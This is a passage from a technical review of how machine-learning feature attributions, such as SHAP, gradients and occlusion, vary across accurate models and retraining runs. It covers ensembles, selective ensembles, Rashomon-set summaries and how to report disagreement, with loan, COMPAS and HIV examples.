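The typical prediction error on the data is again 0.01. However, the explainer occludes the first feature at $(1, 1)$ by evaluating $g(0, 1)$, which is −9 when the ideal output is 1. The occlusion scores are 11 and −9, the same wrong values that the ripple produced for the gradient. If the features were exactly equal, the prediction error would be zero even if any other number replaced the factor of 10.

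| Explainer, at (1, 1) | Ideal predictor | $f$: error at most 0.01 everywhere | $g$: typical error 0.01 on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1, 1 | 11, −9 | 11, −9 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 11, −9 | 11, −9 |
| Occlusion with 0 | 1, 1 | 1.008, 0.992 | 11, −9 |
| Observational SHAP (features averaging 0) | 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Observational SHAP keeps its accuracy because it uses the model only on realistic inputs. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that this holds in general. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ with observational SHAP attributions $\phi(f_1)$ and $\phi(f_2)$,

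$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(f_1) - \phi(f_2) \rVert^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1(X) - f_2(X))^2\big]}$$

where both averages run over the data distribution. If $f_2$ is the ideal predictor, the typical error of the explanation is no larger than the typical error of the prediction. For interventional SHAP, they show that no such bound need exist when features depend on each other. In one of their examples, the model's output on the data shrinks to nothing while its attributions grow without limit.

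The guarantee covers the average error over inputs, so individual explanations can be worse. With a typical prediction error of 0.01, up to 1% of inputs could have attributions that are wrong by 0.1 or more. Unusual inputs are most at risk. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that changing a model only where data are scarce can alter both kinds of SHAP, even when the observational version is computed accurately. This is compatible with the bound because such inputs contribute little to the average.

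The bound also assumes that the explainer uses the true distribution of the features. In practice the explainer has to estimate this distribution, which adds another error. Yeh and colleagues describe an extreme case for an explainer that averages the model's outputs over the examples that match the known features. If each of an input's values is unique in the dataset, the input matches only itself, and every feature gets the same score.

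*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that draws the missing features independently, as interventional SHAP does, but discards combinations outside a region of realistic inputs. This can keep the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs from affecting the explanation, without automatically crediting every correlated feature. The method needs a second model to recognise realistic inputs, and it works only if independent draws sometimes produce one, which they never would with two identical continuous features.

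### Training settings, predictions and explanations

These examples show that accurate models can receive inaccurate explanations, but not how closely model accuracy and explanation accuracy are linked in trained networks. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied this link in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, using an existing collection of small image networks, 30,000 for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All the networks had the same three-layer architecture and random seed but differed in training settings, such as the optimiser, learning rate, dropout rate and scale of the initial weights.

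The researchers measured how much changing each setting altered the prediction for an image and how much it altered the explanation. They correlated the two effects within each of eight groups of networks ranked by accuracy. As a reference, they used an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction and so has a correlation of 1. The real explanation methods were input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

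None of the explainers came close to the reference. For gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation rose with accuracy but stayed moderate, and it fell again in the most accurate 1% of the CIFAR-10 networks. Karimi and colleagues also reassigned the predictions at random and recomputed the explanations, to estimate how much of a setting's influence on the explanation passes through the prediction. They found that very little did for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The gap between the explainers and the reference widened as the networks became more accurate. This worries the researchers because people are more likely to use accurate networks.

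Part of that widening may be a statistical artefact. Accurate networks make similar predictions, so changing a setting alters their predictions less. When one quantity varies less, its correlation with another usually falls, even if the relationship between them is unchanged. For example, a correlation of 0.5 drops to about 0.28 if the spread of the effects on predictions halves. The reference stays at 1 because it copies the prediction exactly.

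The reference is also a questionable ideal. An explanation should reflect how a model reaches its prediction, and two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. For an applicant with average income and tax, $f_A$ and $f_B$ both predict 0 but use different features. If a training setting determines which of the two models is learned, changing it should change the explanation for this applicant but not the prediction.

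The experiment is good evidence that training settings can change explanations in ways that don't show up in predictions, and that higher accuracy doesn't remove this effect. It is weaker evidence about modern image classifiers, because the networks had only about 5,000 weights and the best 1% on CIFAR-10 were 50–57% accurate. The seed was also fixed, so the results describe the effect of deliberate choices rather than chance.

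### What an optimal explainer can mean

For someone who wants to understand a particular model, the target is $E(\hat f, x)$, so neither bias relative to the ideal predictor $f^*$ nor learner variance counts as an error. An optimal explainer computes exactly the quantity its user asked about, and only sampling noise and approximations can make it worse. The best explainer for a model therefore depends on the comparison the user specifies. The gradient $(11, -9)$ is optimal for someone asking how tiny changes affect the rippled model, but it would mislead someone asking about a change of 0.1, because the ripple reverses direction about every 0.003.

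An optimal explainer for someone who wants to learn about the data minimises the expected squared error from $\phi^*$. How close it gets depends on the information it has. An explainer that uses only $f_B$ and the features can recover observational SHAP values closely. In the loan example, it gives tax a score of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the ideal predictor. But it can't recover whether income or tax matters when the two vary separately, because training could also have produced $f_B$ if repayment depended on tax and not on income. For an applicant two standard deviations above average, the ideal interventional score for tax would be 2 in that case and 0 in the original one. The explainer must give the same answer in both cases because it receives the same model, so it will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

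Labels can supply the missing information. If repayment depends on income, a lender that has trained both $f_A$ and $f_B$ needs about 800 more labelled applicants to detect, with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, that $f_A$ predicts better. If income and tax were always equal, no number of applicants would be enough, and the lender would need cases in which one changed without the other.

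## Averaging over models and reporting the spread

If a lender can't tell from its data whether $f_A$ or $f_B$ is closer to the truth, it can still train more models. Averaging their explanations reduces learner variance, and comparing them shows which conclusions depend on a single training run. Neither averaging nor comparing can reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### The average explains the ensemble

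Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the logits (class scores before conversion to probabilities) of $M$ independently trained networks. An ensemble can use their mean as its own output:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} f_s(x), \qquad \nabla \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \nabla f_s(x)$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the average of the models' gradients is exactly the gradient of the ensemble. The same holds for every explainer that is linear in the model, including occlusion, integrated gradients with a shared baseline, and SHAP with shared background data. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) credits this general result to earlier work by Shaikhina and others.

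In the loan example, the mean of $f_A$ and $f_B$ is $0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.49 \times \text{tax}$. Its expected squared error is 1.01, between those of the two models. For the applicant two standard deviations above average, the averaged interventional SHAP values are 1.00 for income and 0.98 for tax. These values correctly explain the ensemble, but not either model. If the lender deployed $f_B$ and explained its decisions with the average, it would tell applicants that income accounted for about half their score, although $f_B$ ignores income. Deploying the ensemble would avoid this, but each prediction would take $M$ times as much computation.

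The explanation must also use the same output as the ensemble. If the ensemble averages probabilities, its gradient is the average of the networks' probability gradients, not the average of their logit gradients. Averaging probability gradients gives uncertain networks more weight. With two classes and equally large logit gradients, a network that gives a class probability 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one that gives it 0.99.

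Taking absolute values before averaging also changes the result. If a feature scores +1 in half the networks and −1 in the other half, its average score is 0 but its average absolute score is 1. The average score is correct for the ensemble, where the effects cancel, but the average absolute score shows that the individual networks rely on the feature.

### How agreement grows with the number of models

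Suppose two teams each train $M$ networks and average the attributions for the same input. Rescale each network's attribution to mean 0 and variance 1 across the features, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two networks' attributions. The covariance between the two averages is still $r$, but the variance of each average falls to $\frac{1 + (M-1)r}{M}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between the averages:

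$$r_M = \frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $M = 10$, this is $4/4.6 = 0.87$. Solving for $M$ gives the number of networks each team needs to reach a chosen correlation.

| Correlation between two single networks | 5 networks each | 10 each | 20 each | Networks each needs for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 51 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 4 |

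The first row matches one of the French news texts described earlier, whose word scores had a correlation of 0.15 between CamemBERT models.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, the teams share no networks, every pair of networks has the same correlation, and all attributions have the same spread. If the runs fall into distinct groups, the formula holds at best on average, because one team may happen to train more networks from one group than the other team does.

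When $r$ is 0, a ranking of the averaged scores is no more repeatable than a ranking from one run. In the example with two identical features, the difference between their scores is normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41 when $\sigma = 1$. Averaging 100 runs reduces this standard deviation to 0.14, so both averaged scores are close to 1, but the two features are still equally likely to score higher.

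Averaging also leaves bias unchanged. It divides the learner variance by the number of runs, $M$, so if only the first of the two features causes the label, the expected squared error of that feature's score is $1 + 0.5/M$. This error is 1.5 for one run and 1.05 for ten, and it stays above 1 however many runs are averaged.

### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues designed ensembles that refuse to predict when their members disagree too much. A selective ensemble works as follows:

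1. Train $n$ networks with independent random draws, such as new initial weights.
2. For each input, count how many networks predict each class. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the votes for the two most popular classes.
3. Calculate the probability that $n_A + n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction.
4. Return the most popular class if this probability is at most a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise abstain.

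At a threshold of 0.05, an ensemble of ten networks returns a label when the vote is nine to one, which has a probability of 0.021. It abstains when the vote is eight to two, which has a probability of 0.109. Five networks are too few for this threshold, since even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625. Larger ensembles need a smaller share of the votes, such as 12 of 15 or 15 of 20.

For any input, a selective ensemble has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of returning a label other than the one the training procedure produces most often. With $\alpha = 0.05$, two such ensembles therefore return different labels at most 10% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover attributions, and it doesn't ensure that the label is correct, since most training runs may make the same error.

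Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. They trained 500 networks for each tabular dataset and 200 for each image dataset, then drew single networks and ensembles from these pools. The table shows the results when only the initial weights varied. The second column gives the share of test inputs on which at least two of the sampled single networks gave different predictions.

| Dataset | Single networks disagree | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks |
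|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Colon tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never returned different labels for the same test input. Ordinary ensembles of 20 networks, which always predict, disagreed with each other on 15.5% of inputs in the German credit data and on 1–3% in the other datasets.

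Abstaining has drawbacks, and they affect some groups more than others. In the German credit data, ensembles of 20 networks abstained for 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. Counting abstentions as errors, these ensembles had an accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary ensembles.

### Attributions before and after averaging

Black and colleagues also compared the networks' input gradients. For single networks on the German credit data, the top-five overlap was 0.27, so two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. The overlap was 0.12 on the seizure data, 0.67 for warfarin dosing, 0.76 on the Taiwanese credit data and 0.83 on the income data.

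The baseline overlap, between explanations of the same network's predictions on different inputs, was 0.20 for German credit and 0.14 for seizures. On the seizure data, retraining the network therefore changed the top features about as much as switching to a different recording.

According to the paper, averaging over models doubled the agreement between attributions on average. The ensemble results appear only in plots. Agreement can't have doubled on the income data, where the overlap was already 0.83, so the largest gains must have come from datasets with low initial agreement. Black and colleagues describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and the formula predicts that each added network raises agreement by less. From the starting correlation of 0.28 on German credit, it gives 0.66 with five networks, 0.80 with ten and 0.89 with twenty.

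Selective ensembles had even more similar attributions on datasets where they often abstained, such as German credit. Part of that improvement comes from leaving the least stable inputs out of the comparison. Applicants in those cases don't get a decision or a more stable explanation.

The averaged gradient also doesn't exactly explain the label that a vote returns. If nine networks have a logit of 0.1 for approval and the tenth has −2, the vote is nine to one in favour, but the averaged gradient explains the mean logit of −0.11, which corresponds to rejection. Such cases should be rare, and a lender can detect them by comparing the vote with the sign of the mean logit.

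Averaging different types of model can also help. Poiret and colleagues combined the three best models for each of their tabular datasets and found that the explanations of these ensembles often agreed more than those of single models.

### The range over all good models

An average combines the models that training happened to produce. Other summaries cover the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature with a version of permutation importance that divides the loss after shuffling by the ordinary loss, instead of subtracting. A value of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over all good models:

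$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

If the Rashomon set contained only $f_A$ and $f_B$, the range would be 1 to 3.00 for income and 1 to 2.85 for tax, so neither feature is necessary on its own. Shuffling both together gives a range of 2.85 to 3.00, which shows that every good model relies heavily on at least one of them. Wide separate ranges can hide this, so correlated features need a joint range too.

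Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to published scores and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds for COMPAS only if at least one good model in the class they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) names criminal justice as a field where mistakes in analysing variable importance have led to confusion and accusations of racial bias.

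The range of a feature's importance across good models doesn't show whether most of them lie near one end, and it depends on the sample of data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023), the size of the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than 10,000 decision trees across 500 resamples of one dataset with 124 examples. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Since 0 means no importance, analysts with these two resamples would disagree about whether good models can do without the feature.

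### A distribution of importance

Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the two sources of variation. They draw $B$ samples from the data with replacement, find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ for each sample, and compute the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ in every model. The result is a cumulative distribution:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\big|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}$$

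This is the average, over the samples, of the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most $k$. With 738 samples, the estimate is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% probability.

In simulations with four known processes, the researchers built an interval for each feature from one training set, then computed its true importance on 500 new datasets. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while each of the other methods they compared failed almost completely for at least one feature. The intervals were also more repeatable. Across 50 independent datasets, their median overlap was 0.69 for the processes with noise, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance.

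The theoretical guarantee assumes that models with losses close to the true process's loss also assign similar importance. That assumption fails when two features are identical. The distribution also depends on how the analyst counts models. For a continuous class, such as linear regression, the method measures the set's volume in coefficient space, so describing the same models with different coefficients could change the result. The distribution is also not the one that repeated training would produce, because training may reach some good models far more often than others.

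The researchers applied the method to gene activity in cells infected with HIV, using sparse decision trees and 100 genes. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. This shows that most good trees use the gene, which is a reasonable ground for studying it further. The researchers present it as strong evidence that good models need the gene, but the range of importance included zero in 96.2% of the samples, so there were usually good models that didn't use it. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells doesn't show how much the result would vary between people.

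### Statements on which all good models agree

Laberge and colleagues report only the statements about attributions that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. For one prediction, they check whether each feature's attribution has the same sign in all the models. For each pair of features that pass, they then check whether all the models rank the same one higher. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking.

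For linear models, the range of any attribution has an exact formula. If $a$ turns the coefficients into the attribution, $A$ is the matrix of average products of the features, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed excess loss, the range extends

$$\sqrt{\epsilon \; a^\top A^{-1} a}$$

on either side of the best model's attribution. The table applies this to the loan applicant, using all linear models within 0.05 of the lowest expected loss.

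| Attribution | Best model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.00 | −0.25 to 4.25 |
| Tax | 0.00 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| Income and tax together | 2.00 | 1.55 to 2.45 |

The sign of each feature's attribution differs between models, so the partial order is empty. In every model, though, the two features together raise the prediction. With a tolerance below 0.04, which excludes $f_B$, income's attribution would also be positive in every remaining model.

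Averaging can hide disagreement between models, as a small experiment by Laberge and colleagues shows. They trained five neural networks on a regression task in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, were interchangeable by design. For the input being explained, four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, as did the average, which scored $x_2$ at 4.65 and $x_1$ at 3.90. The fifth network ranked $x_1$ higher and had the second-lowest test error. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other but still ranks both above $x_3$.

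Unanimity is a strict rule, since it removes a statement that holds for 999 models but fails for one other. Laberge and colleagues defend it partly because majority rule can give contradictory results. If three models rank three features ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majorities don't form a ranking.

Unlike an average, a unanimous statement applies to every model in the set, including the deployed one if it is in the set. Each ranking in the partial order also provably holds for the average attribution and the average rank. But the statements depend heavily on the tolerance, and there is no principled way to choose it. A larger tolerance admits more models, so it can remove unanimous statements but not add any.

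The method also doesn't show which features an unseen model uses. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant who had a score of 6 with a 54-year-old white defendant who had a score of 3. In the best model, race accounted for part of the gap. Among models whose loss was up to 2% higher, race had the opposite effect in some, but age was the most important factor in all of them. The gap can therefore be explained without racial discrimination, but this doesn't show that COMPAS produced it without discrimination. The researchers warn against treating their results as facts about COMPAS, which uses 137 factors, while their models use seven.

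### Limits for neural networks and recent extensions

When good models disagree, the four kinds of summary report different things.

| Summary | Result when good models disagree |
|---|---|
| Average attribution | One intermediate score, which may match no single model |
| Model class reliance | A wide range, with no indication of where most models lie |
| Rashomon importance distribution | A spread of values, with the share of good models at each |
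| Partial order | No statement about the disputed sign or ranking |

The last three can be computed exactly only for certain model classes, such as linear models, kernel regression and sparse decision trees. For random forests, Laberge and colleagues use a subset of the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues left open how to do the calculation for neural networks, and Laberge and colleagues doubt that anyone can realistically estimate such a large set. A pool of retrained networks is a practical substitute, but the range it gives is too narrow if training seldom reaches some of the good models.

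*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes two variants. One plots each good model's importance scores, and the other uses Shapley-based importance and confidence intervals. Apicella and colleagues cite two extensions from 2026. In the first, Cavus and others use an automated search to find good models and combine the curves of each feature's effect across them. In the second, Arslan and others list sparse decision trees in order of increasing loss plus complexity, which should let an analyst see at what tolerance a conclusion stops holding.

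### Training models to agree

Developers can also try to make explanations agree during training. One approach trains two networks together and adds a penalty for the difference between their attributions. In the example with two identical features, the penalty could be

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert^2$$

Without the penalty, runs A and B would end with $w_1 - w_2$ equal to 1 and −1. The penalty pulls these differences towards each other without changing their average, so both runs end at 0, with weights $(1, 1)$. Another pair of runs, with differences of 1 and 0.6, would both end at 0.8, with weights $(1.4, 0.6)$. The networks within each pair have identical weights, but the weights differ between pairs. Developers who use such a penalty should therefore measure stability between separately trained groups of networks.

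A penalty with a fixed target avoids this problem, because every run moves towards the same explanation. As with weight decay, however, every run may be wrong in the same way. The target may also come from the developer's beliefs. A lender could penalise reliance on tax and get models close to $f_A$, or penalise reliance on income and get models close to $f_B$. Either choice would make explanations stable with little effect on accuracy, so stability would not be evidence that the lender had chosen the right feature.

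Penalising gradients may also make them match without making the networks reach their labels in the same way, because two classifiers can assign the same labels with entirely different gradients. Evidence from practice is modest so far. The robust training method for text classifiers described earlier made explanations more alike, but a large share of the top words still differed.

### Reporting the spread

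Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged attribution only with a measure of disagreement, such as each score's standard deviation across models or the share of models in which the feature ranks in the top k. They also suggest treating inputs with strong disagreement as uncertain instead of giving a single unqualified explanation.

Suppose half of 20 training runs produce $f_A$ and half produce $f_B$. The loan applicant's income then has an average score of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 1.00, and it ranks first in half the runs. The standard error of the average is only about 0.22, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows. It measures how precisely the lender knows the average, while the standard deviation measures how far a single retrained model's score may be from that average. Reporting only the standard error would make the explanation look much more stable than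 it is. The lender should also report the sum of the two scores, which hardly varies because it is either 2.00 or 1.96.

**Auditing one model.** The auditor should explain the deployed model and report the explainer's settings and how much the explanation varies over the explainer's random draws. An average over retrained models would not describe the deployed system, unless that system is the ensemble of those models. Retraining is still useful for finding out whether a fault is likely to return in the next version. Apicella and colleagues advise recording the software, the hardware, and separate random states for the initial weights, data order and dropout, so that a run can be reproduced.

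When a lender gives reasons for a decision, they have to come from the model that made it, even if many retrained models would give different ones. The lender should separately record how often retraining changes the decision or its main reasons, and could refer unstable cases to a person. If such cases are common, it could deploy an ensemble that averages the models' logits. The average of the models' attributions would then be the exact explanation of the ensemble's output. The lender also needs to test counterfactual advice separately on retrained models.

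**Drawing scientific conclusions.** Variation between models is part of the uncertainty about a scientific result. A researcher should state which property of the data the explanation estimates, then report the average with an interval from refitted models and the range over good models of more than one type. Correlated features should also be given a joint result. A feature that matters in every good model is a strong candidate for an experiment. If it matters in only some, another feature may be able to replace it. In the HIV study, testing a gene's function in the laboratory would cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so a shorter list of candidates is useful even though only the tests can show which genes affect the virus.
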